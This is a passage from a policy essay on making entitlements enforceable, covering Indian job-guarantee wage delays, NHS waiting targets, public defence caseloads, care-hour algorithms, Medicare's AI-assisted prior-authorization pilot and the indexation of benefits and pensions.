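A state lost money by refusing work under the old law, but under the new one, a state that has used up its allocation saves at least 150 rupees for every day of work it refuses, even if it pays the allowance in full. States rarely paid the allowance under the old law, and a state that doesn't pay it under the new one saves 300 rupees a day.

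States might provide the work anyway, because they want the roads and ponds that workers build and they want rural workers' votes. A state that pays 40 percent of the wages also has more reason to stop fraud. The ministry says it releases money according to actual demand and has set timelines for each official (IANS, *Wages credited directly under VB-G RAM G scheme*, 2026). But Bihar, Madhya Pradesh and Jharkhand have formally objected to the new split, and two of those states are run by the party that governs nationally. The analyst Dhananjay Sinha estimates that state spending will rise fourfold to 353 billion rupees this financial year (Sangeetha G, *VB G RAM G*, 2026).

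The penalty for late wages is still 0.05 percent a day. The software must still count the delay until the day of deposit, but the list of stages to be timed still ends with the payment order. States must now bear the cost of compensation. They may recover it from the officials or agencies responsible, but a state will find it hard to collect from the central government that funds it. The central government therefore still has little financial reason to pay quickly.

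By September 24 the new programme had provided 317 million days of work and made 37.6 million payments, according to a government factsheet in IANS's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026). These totals do not show how many payments were on time. At the average wage of 283 rupees, wages came to about 90 billion rupees, and the government had approved a first instalment of 259 billion. Even allowing for materials, most places should have had enough money then.

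Some workers still waited for their wages. In October a Karnataka minister ordered notices to hundreds of officials over late wages in 311 village councils. The councils had already received the funds, so the cause there was local officials, not a shortage of central money. According to webindia123's *Karnataka Minister orders action over delay in employment guarantee wage payments* (2026), the minister said that people were avoiding the scheme and migrating, even in a drought. The Tamil newspaper Dinamalar reported that workers in Madurai had gone six weeks without pay.

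The amount of work has also fallen. Official data cited in Hindustan Times' *Employment generation slowed under VB-G Ram G* (2026) show far fewer workdays than a year earlier, in what is normally the busiest season. Sinha found that the June quarter had the fewest workdays in twelve years. That quarter ended before the new law began, so the law's funding rules cannot have caused the fall directly. Nitnaware's *Rural workers' groups demand halt to VB-GRAMG Act rollout* (2026) reports that a coalition of workers' groups alleged in June that officials were restricting work ahead of the change.

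### England's 18-week standard

Patients in England have a right to start non-urgent hospital treatment within 18 weeks of referral. If the hospital cannot meet this deadline, they can ask to be treated elsewhere, but they receive no compensation. Ministers have instead relied on putting pressure on hospital managers. In the early 2000s they published ratings of hospitals and threatened to dismiss the managers of the worst ones.

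In 2000 many patients waited over a year to be admitted, but by the end of 2005 hardly anyone waited more than six months. Carol Propper and colleagues (2008) compared England with Scotland, which did not threaten managers in the same way, and concluded that the English targets had reduced long waits. Under the 18-week target that came next, the share of admitted patients who had waited less than 18 weeks rose from about half in early 2007 to about nine in ten by the end of 2008.

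In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined how hospitals responded to the earlier targets. Auditors had found nine hospital trusts improperly adjusting their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for first appointments by postponing follow-up appointments, which did not count. At least 25 patients lost some of their sight because of the delays. Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours of arrival, so some kept them waiting outside in ambulances. Bevan and Hood accepted that reported performance had improved dramatically, but argued that nobody had audited the figures well enough to know how much of the improvement was real.

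The 18-week target at first counted patients only when they were treated, so a hospital's figures got worse if it treated someone who had waited 30 weeks, but not if it left that person on the list. In 2012 the government added a rule that 92 percent of people still waiting must have waited less than 18 weeks, and it later dropped the older measures. Hospitals can still improve the new figure by treating patients who are approaching 18 weeks before those who passed that point long ago.

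The NHS has missed the 92 percent standard for about ten years. In late 2025 only about 62 percent of the roughly 7.3 million cases on the list had waited less than 18 weeks. The government aims to meet the standard again by March 2029. Demand had outgrown staff and beds even before the pandemic made the backlog much worse. Targets can make hospitals use their existing staff and beds better, but they do not provide more of either.

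### Writing a deadline that binds

The payment period should start when the recipient does something they can prove, such as handing in an application or finishing a week's work. If it starts when an official closes a register or declares an application complete, the official can delay it. A dated receipt helps if the payer has to issue it on the spot. If papers are missing, the text can give the payer a few days to ask for them, once, and pause the payment period only while the claimant is looking for them.

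The clock should stop when the recipient can spend the money. About 2.5 percent of the Indian payments in the 2021–22 sample failed on the way to the bank, and the clock should keep running when a transfer fails. India's rule already specified the day of deposit, yet the ministry's software applied a different rule for years. A drafter can therefore require the payer to publish the code or formula that counts the days, and to take the dates from the banks or another body that does not owe the money. The Indian researchers could expose the problem only because the programme put its payment records online.

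Compensation should arrive in the same transfer as the late payment, without the recipient having to claim it or an official having to approve it. India's rules provided for payment by default if officials failed to decide in time, but the approval step remained and most of the money never arrived. The recipient should also have a single debtor. If two levels of government share the work, the one that makes the payment can owe the whole penalty and then recover the other's share, preferably by deducting it from money it already owes the other government.

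The penalty has to exceed what the payer gains by waiting, after allowing for poor enforcement:

Effective penalty = stated rate × share of delay counted × share of compensation paid

Based on the Indian figures for 2016–17, the stated penalty rate would have had to be about 270 percent a year to match a borrowing cost of 7 percent. Counting every day of delay and paying every claim would have done far more than raising the rate. A daily charge also works better than a single fine at a deadline, because it gives the payer a reason to hurry afterwards.

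Even when penalties for late payment are well enforced, a payer can avoid them by taking longer to accept claims or by rejecting more of them. An Indian state can avoid paying wages late by offering less work. Drafters therefore need to set a deadline for the decision as well as for the payment, and refusing someone who qualifies should always cost the payer more than serving them. If the payer has a fixed budget, compensation for one month's delay will also use up money for the next month's wages. A standing appropriation for both wages and compensation prevents that, provided the government that controls the budget cannot cap it.

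## Specifying the quality of a service

An allocator that owes a service can meet every deadline and still provide a worse service than before. Users may know that the service is bad but be unable to prove it in court, as with a patient whose nurse is careless. They can also miss failings altogether. For example, a defendant who pleads guilty may never learn about a witness the lawyer did not phone.

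### How a fixed price rewards harmful savings

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, modelled a service whose quality the buyer and the provider can both see but neither can prove in court. Their main example was a prison, but the reasoning also applies to a nursing home.

The government agrees a fixed price for a basic service, but the contract leaves many details open, such as how experienced the staff must be. The provider can put effort into cutting costs, which usually makes the service worse, or into improving the service. Neither kind of change breaks the contract, so the decision belongs to whoever has residual control, which is the right to decide what the contract leaves open.

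A private contractor has that right and keeps whatever it saves. Suppose it can save 10 by replacing experienced night nurses with trainees, which harms patients by the equivalent of 15. The contractor makes the change, for an overall loss of 5. A government that noticed could pay the contractor 12 to keep the nurses, and both the contractor and the public would be better off than if the change went ahead. But the payment would give the contractor a reason to come up with another harmful plan.

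The contractor gains less from improvements because it has to persuade the government to pay extra for them, and the model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. A public manager needs approval for savings as well as improvements, and the government considers the harm to users before it agrees. But the government can also replace the manager and keep some of the manager's ideas, which gives the manager less reason to look for any.

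In symbols, effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) and harms users by b(e), while effort i on quality brings an improvement of β(i) after its running costs. The best result for everyone together requires

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1

so the last unit of each kind of effort is worth exactly what it costs. The contractor ignores the harm and gets half of any improvement, so it chooses c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1. The public manager chooses (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1, where λ is the share of the gains that the government could not obtain without that manager.

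Suppose the saving is c(e) = 4√e, the harm is b(e) = e and the improvement is β(i) = 4√i. The total gain is the saving minus the harm, plus the improvement, minus the effort.

| Who runs the service | Saving | Harm to users | Improvement | Effort | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible result | 4 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Private contractor | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Public manager, irreplaceable (λ = 1) | 2.67 | 0.44 | 4 | 1.44 | 4.8 |
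| Public manager, partly replaceable (λ = ½) | 1.60 | 0.16 | 2 | 0.41 | 3.0 |

The contractor saves twice as much as it should and does four times as much harm, but overall it does about as well as the partly replaceable public manager, who does little harm but also improves little. Hart and colleagues conclude that private provision is better when savings hardly affect quality, as with rubbish collection. Public provision is better when the harm is nearly as large as the saving and there is little to improve, which they think is true of prisons. They exclude cases like the night nurses, where the harm exceeds the saving, but note the model could easily include them.

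Their evidence was thin. Over fifteen months, a private prison in Tennessee reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two comparable state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state still rated all three highly, and the private prison may have reported more carefully. Stronger evidence came later from American nursing homes. Atul Gupta and colleagues found that when private equity firms bought the homes, deaths among short-stay Medicare patients rose by about a tenth and nurse staffing fell. Medicare largely fixes what it pays for such patients, so an owner that spends less on their care keeps the difference.

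The model's case for public provision depends on officials acting for society as a whole. An official under pressure to save money may approve the trainee nurses as readily as a contractor would. Public provision therefore protects users only if the government wants to deliver the service.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

A buyer who cannot measure all of a service may be tempted to reward the part they can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, examined how such rewards affect a worker with several tasks. Their model can explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

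Suppose a home carer works eight hours a day and makes eight visits. The agency can count her visits but cannot observe how well she looks after people. If it starts paying per visit, she can double her income by making sixteen half-hour visits, and each patient loses the time she used to spend checking for bedsores or talking. On a fixed wage she gains nothing by rushing, but the agency has to rely on her conscience, and a lazy carer may make few visits and give poor care. Paying per visit does less damage if a good visit takes no longer than a bad one, because she can then make more visits without giving worse care.

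An English hospital met its target for first appointments by postponing follow-ups, which the target did not cover. An entitlement can cause the same kind of neglect even when no bonus is at stake, because a court that enforces only the measurable terms gives the provider a stronger reason to meet those terms than the rest.

### The right to a lawyer

In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that states must provide a lawyer to people who face serious criminal charges and cannot afford one. Clarence Gideon had defended himself in Florida against a charge of breaking into a pool hall, and the judge had sentenced him to five years in prison. At his retrial he had a lawyer, and the jury acquitted him.

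The ruling set no minimum time that a lawyer must spend on a case. In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), the court set a test for claims that a lawyer did the job badly. A convicted person must show that the lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness, and that there was a reasonable probability of a different result without the errors. Judges must strongly presume that the lawyer acted reasonably.

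This test rarely catches overload. Courts normally apply it only after a conviction, when many prisoners no longer have a right to a free lawyer to argue the point. The prisoner has to identify particular errors, but an overloaded lawyer's errors are mostly omissions, such as interviews that never took place, which don't appear in a transcript. Most convicted people pleaded guilty, so they have to show that with better advice they would have insisted on a trial. A lawyer with 300 other clients may also have made no error that a judge would recognise in this prisoner's case, even though the clients as a group received far too little of the lawyer's time.

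There are good reasons for a strict test. Many bad results follow from sensible tactics, and judges who know that a trial ended badly can easily mistake those tactics for poor ones. A looser test would also reopen many convictions years later, when witnesses have died or forgotten what they saw. These are reasons to be cautious about overturning verdicts, but they do not justify leaving caseloads unchecked before trial.

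The *National Public Defense Workload Study* (2023) estimated how much time a proper defence takes. It reviewed 17 studies of individual states from 2005 to 2022, then asked 33 experienced criminal defence lawyers for estimates using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, discuss them and revise them until they agree. The averages ranged from 13.5 hours for the simplest type of case to 286 hours for a case that could lead to life in prison without parole.

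Guidelines from 1973 implied only 13.9 hours for a felony and 5.2 for a misdemeanour, according to the ABA Journal. Those figures correspond to 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanours in a year of 2,080 working hours. At the new study's average of 57 hours for a felony drug case, 150 such cases would take 8,550 hours, the work of more than four full-time lawyers. The panel consisted of defence lawyers, who may overstate what their own work requires. They estimated the hours lawyers should spend, because the hours overloaded lawyers actually spend would have been a poor guide to what a case needs. Even if their figure for drug cases is double what it should be, a lawyer with 150 of them has only about half the time needed.

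Some states pay private lawyers a fixed or capped fee for each case, which is close to the contract that Hart and colleagues modelled. In For the Defense, a magazine for defence lawyers, one lawyer describes a $750 cap that came to $15 an hour for the work the case required. A lawyer who spent five hours on the same case would earn $150 an hour. The article reports that most competent lawyers refuse such appointments and that those who accept have an incentive to do the bare minimum.

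In February 2025, 4,117 people in Oregon who qualified for a public defender did not have one. A year later the state's Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Roberts* that courts must ordinarily dismiss the charges if a defendant has gone without a lawyer for more than 60 days in a misdemeanour case or 90 days in a felony case. According to a summary by Oregon Legislative Counsel, the court was concerned that a long wait can pressure people into giving up their right to a lawyer. Prosecutors can bring the charges again, but Jefferson Public Radio's *Jackson County prosecutor warns Oregon Supreme Court ruling could hurt public safety* (2026) reported that one county would drop charges against more than 100 people within a week.

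The number of people without a lawyer has since fallen to 787, and much of the fall came from dropped charges. By the end of February 2026 the number was 1,438, down more than 42 percent since January. *Director's Report* (Sanchagrin, 2026) attributes that decrease mainly to dismissals under *Roberts*. Multnomah County, which includes Portland, reports that 2,119 cases were dismissed statewide.

OPB's *Oregon Public Defense Commission has more work to do, audit says* (2026) reports that state auditors found the commission, which has a budget of $707 million, could not tell how well its defence lawyers performed, or even whether they did the work they billed for. Under *Roberts*, the state faces a penalty if it fails to appoint a lawyer in time, and the quickest way to avoid that penalty is to give the case to a lawyer who already has too many. Without better records, nobody can tell how often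 this happens.

In Massachusetts, private lawyers who handle most of the state's public defence work stopped taking new cases in May 2025 over pay that started at $65 an hour. That July the courts began releasing defendants who had been in jail for more than seven days without a lawyer, and dismissing cases after 45 days without one. Legislators then raised the hourly rate by $20 in two steps and funded hundreds of new staff lawyers. Pay and vacancies are easy to count, and the crisis forced legislators to act on both. If caseloads had risen by as much instead, every defendant would still formally have had a lawyer, and no judge would have had to release anyone.

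### Formulas that set hours of care

The core of home care, the number of hours, can be measured. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours a disabled person on Medicaid needed. The state then adopted an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire and assigned each group a number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours a week. The algorithm gave her 32, although her condition had not improved, and the nurse who assessed her could not explain why.

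Arkansas argued that nurses had treated similar people differently and that a formula would be fairer. But the software contained mistakes. One, in how it handled cerebral palsy, affected hundreds of people and lowered the hours of most of them. Assessors could also give accurate but misleading answers. One recorded that a person had no foot problems because the foot had been amputated. In 2018 a state judge stopped Arkansas from using the formula because officials had adopted it without giving the public proper notice and a chance to comment.

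Idaho used a formula to set budgets for the care of adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell sharply in 2011, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A lawsuit forced the state to release it, and experts found that the developers had thrown out about two-thirds of their records because the data were incomplete or did not make sense. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional right to due process. He ordered the state to test it regularly, improve the appeals process and make sure recipients had someone suitable to help them appeal.

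The Arkansas and Idaho rulings made it easier for recipients to challenge the numbers, but neither court decided how many hours of care a disabled person needs. The Arkansas ruling concerned how the state had adopted its formula, so a state that follows the right steps could in principle adopt an equally harsh one. The Idaho ruling went further by requiring the formula to work.

A published formula is also easier to check than a nurse's private judgement, because outsiders can run it on real cases and find its mistakes. A drafter who uses a formula can require the state to publish the code and test it on past cases before it takes effect. The text can also let a nurse who knows the patient add hours, and keep the old hours in place until an appeal is over. The state may then press nurses not to add hours, so the text should also require it to publish how often they do.

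### Prediction tools in Medicare Advantage

Under Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the government pays insurers a fixed monthly amount for each member, adjusted for the member's health. An insurer that ends a nursing-home stay a week early therefore keeps the money it would have spent on that week.

UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, owned a company whose tool, nH Predict, estimated how long patients recovering from illness or injury would need care by comparing them with similar past patients. The families of two patients who had died sued in 2023, alleging that the company used the predictions to cut off care against doctors' advice. They put the tool's error rate at 90 percent because more than nine in ten appealed denials were overturned. This is weak evidence of the overall error rate, since only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, and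 those with the strongest cases were probably more likely to do so. But with so few appeals, wrongful denials could also be common without the insurer having to reverse many of them.

UnitedHealth said that the tool only guided its staff and did not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but let the families pursue a claim for breach of contract. The insurer had stated in its policy documents that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. A court can much more easily check whether a doctor or a program made a decision than whether a patient needed another week of care. Since 2024 federal rules have also required these insurers to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, but a doctor who signs whatever the tool suggests may appear to comply.

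A US Senate subcommittee found that, before the lawsuit, UnitedHealth had gone from refusing 10.9 percent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 to refusing 22.7 percent in 2022. The increase does not prove that the tool caused wrongful denials, because doctors may have requested more unnecessary care, but such requests would have had to rise sharply in two years to explain it.

### Paying vendors for denials

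In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began testing AI-assisted reviews in the traditional programme. Its pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), covers 41 types of service, including steroid injections for back pain, in six states. Doctors can ask a private technology company for approval in advance, or treat the patient and let the company review the bill before Medicare pays it.

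CMS has a serious case for the pilot. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, which rewards them for doing too much, just as a fixed price rewards a provider for doing too little. The agency cited an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is waste, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Unnecessary operations also expose patients to pain and risk. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes advance review as a way to protect patients from clinically unsupported care, and Medicare's coverage rules remain unchanged.

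The dispute is mostly about how the vendors earn their money. CMS pays them nothing for an approval. For each denial that stands, it pays

regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25 percent × quality multiplier

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare spends when a patient in the area has the service. The discount removes the share of claims that Medicare was already refusing as medically unnecessary. The multiplier is 100 percent for a quality score of at least 85, 95 percent for scores from 60 to 84, and 90 percent for lower scores.

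If the benchmark is $1,000 and the discount is 4 percent, a vendor with a high score earns $240 for a denial, and one with the worst possible score earns $216. The multiplier alone is therefore a weak deterrent, because a vendor whose score falls from the top band to the bottom can make up the loss by issuing about 11 percent more denials that stand.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists other safeguards that the agency relies on. A clinician must review every denial. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the vendor bears the cost of each repeat review. The vendor also loses its payment if it later approves the request or the patient wins an appeal. CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment or expel a vendor. Doctors whose requests nearly always succeed can become exempt from review.

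These rules make a wrongful denial unprofitable if doctors contest it. Suppose each extra review costs the vendor $50, and doctors who resubmit a wrongly denied request succeed the first time. The vendor loses money on wrongful denials if doctors contest more than 83 percent of them, because 0.17 × $240 roughly equals 0.83 × $50. If they contest half, the vendor gains an average of $95 per wrongful denial. The vendor is paid the same for a correct denial as for a wrongful one that the doctor was too busy to contest. Audits could correct this, but only if they are frequent and the penalties are large. The contractors that normally process Medicare claims do not have this incentive, because the agency reimburses their review costs.

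The first months went badly in several states. Letters released through a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, show that CMS confronted four of the six vendors between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to take about two weeks were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. Cohen (2026), writing for the foundation in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the records also contain reports of harm to patients. Hanson notes that the letters themselves do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. Genzeon and Zyter, the Arizona vendor, blamed most of the trouble on a rushed start and said they had largely fixed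 it.

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the pilot states with the rest of the country. *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) reports that in the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15 percent fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other targeted services. The gap was largest in the first three months and then narrowed. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) adds that use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly, so a general fall in treatment is unlikely to explain the result.

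Neprash says the study cannot establish whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The pilot is a soft revocation if the care was necessary, but if it was wasteful, patients have lost nothing and taxpayers have gained. The narrowing gap is consistent with either, since some patients may have received delayed treatment later and doctors may have learned how to word their requests. To find out, CMS could have independent doctors review a random sample of denied requests without knowing the vendor's decision, then follow the patients for a year.

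GAO, Congress's auditor, decided in May that the notice launching the pilot was a rule that the health department should have submitted to Congress. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the department replied that the pilot does not change eligibility, coverage or payment rules. The department is right if Medicare consists only of those rules, but patients also depend on who applies them and what that person earns by refusing. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. Temporary government funding runs out on December 11, so opponents may try to stop the pilot through the next spending bill.

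### What a drafter can require instead

A judge cannot enforce "good care" directly, so a drafter has to protect it by specifying something else. Input requirements, such as a minimum number of staff per patient or a maximum number of cases per lawyer, are the easiest to enforce. The workload study's hours could be used to set a cap, so that a lawyer who has taken on 2,080 hours of work in a year can refuse more. But if the state hires no more lawyers, clients who have a lawyer will get a better defence while others go without one.

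Providers can also meet a rule about inputs, such as staffing, by using cheaper ones. Hart and colleagues recount that ESMOR, which ran an American immigration detention centre in the 1990s, had a contract specifying what kinds of workers to hire but still employed former warehouse guards. Min Chen and David Grabowski studied minimum staffing rules for nursing homes in California and Ohio, and found that homes added direct-care staff but used a less skilled mix of them and cut other workers. Serious violations still declined, so the rules did some good. Minimum input rules work best against gross neglect, such as one nurse for sixty patients, and have little effect on a nurse who is present but careless.

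Measuring outcomes has the advantage that users care about results, and Oregon's auditors recommend that the state define competent counsel and track how clients fare. But a lawyer's acquittal rate depends heavily on whether the clients are guilty, and the death rate among a surgeon's patients depends on how ill they were. When New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgeons, David Dranove and colleagues found that hospitals shifted surgery towards healthier patients and that sicker patients did worse. Statisticians can adjust for the risks they have data on, but a doctor who sees the patient knows about others. Outcome measures are safer if providers cannot choose their users and if the figures lead to an investigation rather than an automatic change in pay.

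An inspector can notice things that no drafter could list in advance. A senior lawyer who reads twenty randomly chosen files will soon see whether anyone interviewed the witnesses. Inspection fails when it checks paperwork instead of the service itself. Many of the American Correctional Association's 463 standards for adult prisons required a written policy without specifying what it should contain. Inspection also fails when providers know the date. American nursing homes have tended to raise staffing around their annual inspections and lower it afterwards.

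Inspectors need protection as well. ESMOR told guards not to share information with federal officials on the premises, and encouraged the government to reassign an official who had complained. The government knew of some violations but did not enforce the contract, and months later the detainees rioted. A text can require inspectors to visit unannounced and publish every report, and it can give them a budget that the provider's funder cannot cut. Inspectors will still judge for themselves what counts as good, and they may disagree with each other.

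Letting users choose their provider avoids the need to prove that a service is poor. A patient who dislikes a carer can switch without convincing a judge, and if funding moves with the patient, the carer's agency loses income. Hart and colleagues consider the argument for choice very strong for schools, because parents can judge them to some extent and often have several nearby. The argument fails badly for prisons, since inmates might choose the one with the most drugs or the easiest escape.

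Users can also choose a provider on the wrong evidence. Carol Propper and colleagues found that when English hospitals competed for business in the 1990s, those with more competitors cut waiting times but had higher death rates from heart attacks. Buyers could see the waiting times but not the death rates, which nobody published. Some users can't compare providers at all well, since someone under arrest has little chance to compare lawyers and a stroke patient has no time to compare hospitals. Providers may also turn away people whose care is expensive, so a text that offers choice should require them to accept anyone while they have room, and should provide for higher payments for people with greater needs.

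The last option is to pay cash and let recipients buy the service. A judge can verify the amount, and the allocator can no longer save money by making the service worse. In an experiment that began in the late 1990s, Arkansas gave randomly chosen disabled people on Medicaid a monthly allowance to hire their own carers, including relatives. Those given the allowance were more satisfied and had fewer unmet needs than people who relied on agencies, and their health was no worse. Their care cost more, partly because agencies had often failed to supply all the care they owed.

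Cash is a poor substitute for a service whose quality people cannot judge, such as a criminal defence, or for one that nobody sells nearby. It also cannot replace insurance, because a flat payment large enough to cover one person's cancer treatment would be far too large for everyone else. If the amount varies with need, someone has to assess the need, and a bad formula can reduce a cash budget just as easily as it can reduce hours of service. The drafter also has to choose an index for updating the payment. Care is mostly labour, so its price tends to rise with wages, and an allowance tied to consumer prices would usually buy fewer hours each year.

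## Keeping pace when others grow richer

A benefit that keeps its purchasing power still falls behind other people's incomes when those incomes grow faster than prices. Whether its recipients have lost anything depends on what the guarantee is for.

If average real income grows at a rate g and a guaranteed income only keeps up with prices, then after t years the ratio of the guaranteed income to the average is 1/(1+g)^t of what it was. After twenty years at 10 percent, roughly the rate at which China's economy grew from 1990 to 2010, average real income has risen 6.73-fold and the ratio has fallen to about 15 percent of its original level. Someone who started on half the average income would end on about 7 percent of it, though they could still buy the same things as before.

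### Linen shirts and leather shoes

Adam Smith counted something as a necessity if custom made it shameful to go without. The Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, he wrote, but a day labourer in eighteenth-century Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. In *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, the economist Amartya Sen (1983) built a theory of poverty on this example. He distinguished a commodity, such as a shirt, from a capability, something a person is able to do or be. The capability to appear in public without shame is the same in rich and poor countries, but it takes more commodities in rich ones.

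Shame is only one reason needs rise. Where most families own cars, bus services may be poor, so a family without a car can find it harder to get around than it would in a poorer country. Shops may also change how they sell food when most families own freezers. A benefit that buys what it bought fifty years ago can therefore leave people less able to travel and shop than its first recipients were.

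The sociologist Peter Townsend thought that need was relative to time and place, and that people were poor if they lacked the resources to take part in the ordinary life of their community. A standard of sufficiency that followed only prices would not account for new goods and obligations, so he proposed, for lack of a better criterion, that it should follow average real incomes. The choice of standard greatly affected British estimates of poverty. Surveys of York that kept a fixed standard found that poverty among working-class people fell from 31 percent in 1936 to less than 3 percent in 1951. Townsend drew his line 40 percent above the basic rate of public assistance, plus rent, and found that one in seven Britons were poor in 1960.

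Sen welcomed Townsend's challenge to the old figures but rejected a purely relative standard. He argued that someone who can buy only one Cadillac a day is not poor just because the neighbours can buy two. In the Dutch "hunger winter" of 1944–45, starvation was so widespread that comparing each person with the average would have missed much of it. Sen called tying the standard to average incomes ad hoc, because the things people need respond to general prosperity slowly and in complicated ways.

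Sen's view implies that a guarantee should usually rise faster than prices, but it doesn't specify by how much. The right increase depends on what people currently need in order to work, study and see their friends. Researchers at Loughborough University have estimated these needs for Britain since 2008 by asking groups of ordinary people to agree on a list of what a household needs, then pricing the list. A text that uses this method must also name the community whose customs count. Mark Peacock shows that Sen's approach allows for "affluent poor" people, who have plenty by most standards but too little for the community they belong to.

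### Having enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), reprinted in *On Inequality* (2015), that what matters morally is that each person has enough. If everyone did, it would not matter in itself that some had more. *Alienating Equality*, in First Things, quotes his worry that people who compare themselves with others stop asking what they need for their own lives.

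On this view, a recipient whose income falls from half the average to 7 percent of it has no complaint, provided the original amount was enough and still is. If a car becomes necessary for getting to work, the old amount is no longer enough, so Frankfurt and Sen could both support an increase to cover the car. Frankfurt and Townsend disagree about a recipient who has everything needed for a satisfying life but is still far behind everyone else.

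Frankfurt's standard is difficult to put into law. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* describes his "enough" as a level of reasonable contentment that can vary with a person's aims and circumstances. A legislature would have to replace it with one amount for everybody, or a few amounts for broad groups, and then decide when to raise them.

### A hundred plots of land

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch pointed out that growth cannot give everyone more of some things. Factories can make more shirts, but a town has only so many houses near its centre, and a quiet beach stops being quiet once everyone can afford to go there. Hirsch called these positional goods. People's share of them depends on how much they can spend compared with others.

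Suppose there are 100 plots of land, and everyone spends a quarter of their income on land and the rest on other goods, whose prices never change. Total income is 100 units, so people spend 25 units on land and each plot costs 0.25. A group living on a guarantee has 20 units of income, which buys 20 plots and 15 units of other goods. Everyone else's income after tax then rises 6.73-fold, from 80 units to 538. The group's position now depends on how the guarantee adjusts:

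| Rule for the group's income | Income | Plots | Other goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the growth | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Fixed in money | 20 | 3.6 | 15 |
| Exact cost-of-living index | 30.9 | 5.4 | 23.2 |
| Enough to buy the original basket | 44.1 | 7.6 | 33.1 |
| A fifth of all income | 134.6 | 20 | 100.9 |

If the guarantee stays fixed in money, the group still spends 5 units on land but gets less of it, because other people's bids have raised the price of a plot to 1.40. An index that left out land would show no inflation, because no other prices have risen. The loss of land is as bad for the group as losing 35 percent of its original income would have been.

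Under an exact cost-of-living index, people receive just enough to be as well off as before, by their own preferences. Since the group always spends a quarter of its income on land, its income has to rise with the fourth root of the price of land. That price rises 5.69-fold, and the fourth root of 5.69 is 1.54, so the group needs 54 percent more income. It then buys 5.4 plots instead of 20, and 54 percent more of everything else, and is as satisfied as before. The group receives more under an index based on the original basket, because that index covers the cost of all 20 plots even though the group prefers to spend much of the money on other things.

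Frankfurt would not object to the exact index if the group had enough at the start. Hirsch's argument is relevant to what the index treats as compensation, since the group has lost nearly three-quarters of its land and received more shirts and furniture instead. Even if the group spent its whole income on land, it could buy fewer than 19 plots, and it started with 20.

Sen's judgement would depend on what the land was for. If it was for gardens, more furniture may make up for it. If it was for homes within reach of work and 5.4 plots are too few to house everyone, no amount of furniture will make up for it, and the calculation is wrong to assume that people will always accept enough of other goods in exchange for land. Townsend would compare the group with how the rest of society now lives. Everyone else's consumption of other goods has risen almost sevenfold and the group's by about half,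 so the group may be unable to join in much of what has become normal. His link to average real incomes would put the guarantee close to the last row of the table, which costs more than four times as much as the exact index.

A cheaper option for a drafter worried mainly about land is to guarantee the land itself. If the group had a secure right to 10 plots, for instance through public housing, others could not outbid it for them, and its cash income could follow the prices of other goods.

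### Britain's earnings link

Britain's basic state pension was worth 26 percent of average full-time earnings in 1979, according to *The triple lock* (Cribb, Emmerson and Karjalainen, 2023). The following year Margaret Thatcher's government stopped linking the pension to earnings and tied it to prices alone. Later governments of both parties kept the price link, and by 2008 the pension had fallen to less than 16 percent of earnings.

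A single person's pension rose from £23.30 a week in November 1979 to £75.50 in April 2002, but ministers told Parliament that a link to earnings would have raised it to £102.60 (Hansard, 2002). They also said that keeping the old rule, under which the pension followed earnings or prices, whichever rose faster, would have cost an extra £0.2 billion in 1980–81 and £10.9 billion in 1997–98, both in 1997–98 prices (Hansard, 1997). Parliament voted openly for the new rule once, and the annual saving then grew about fiftyfold without another vote to cut the pension.

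In April 2000 the pension, which was linked to prices, rose by only 75p a week because inflation was 1.1 percent. The increase caused such an outcry that the government added £5 the next year, as LCP's *Can the Chancellor escape his pensions triple lock?* recounts. Labour later promised to restore the earnings link, and the coalition government that followed went further by introducing the triple lock. Since 2011 the pension has risen each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5 percent.

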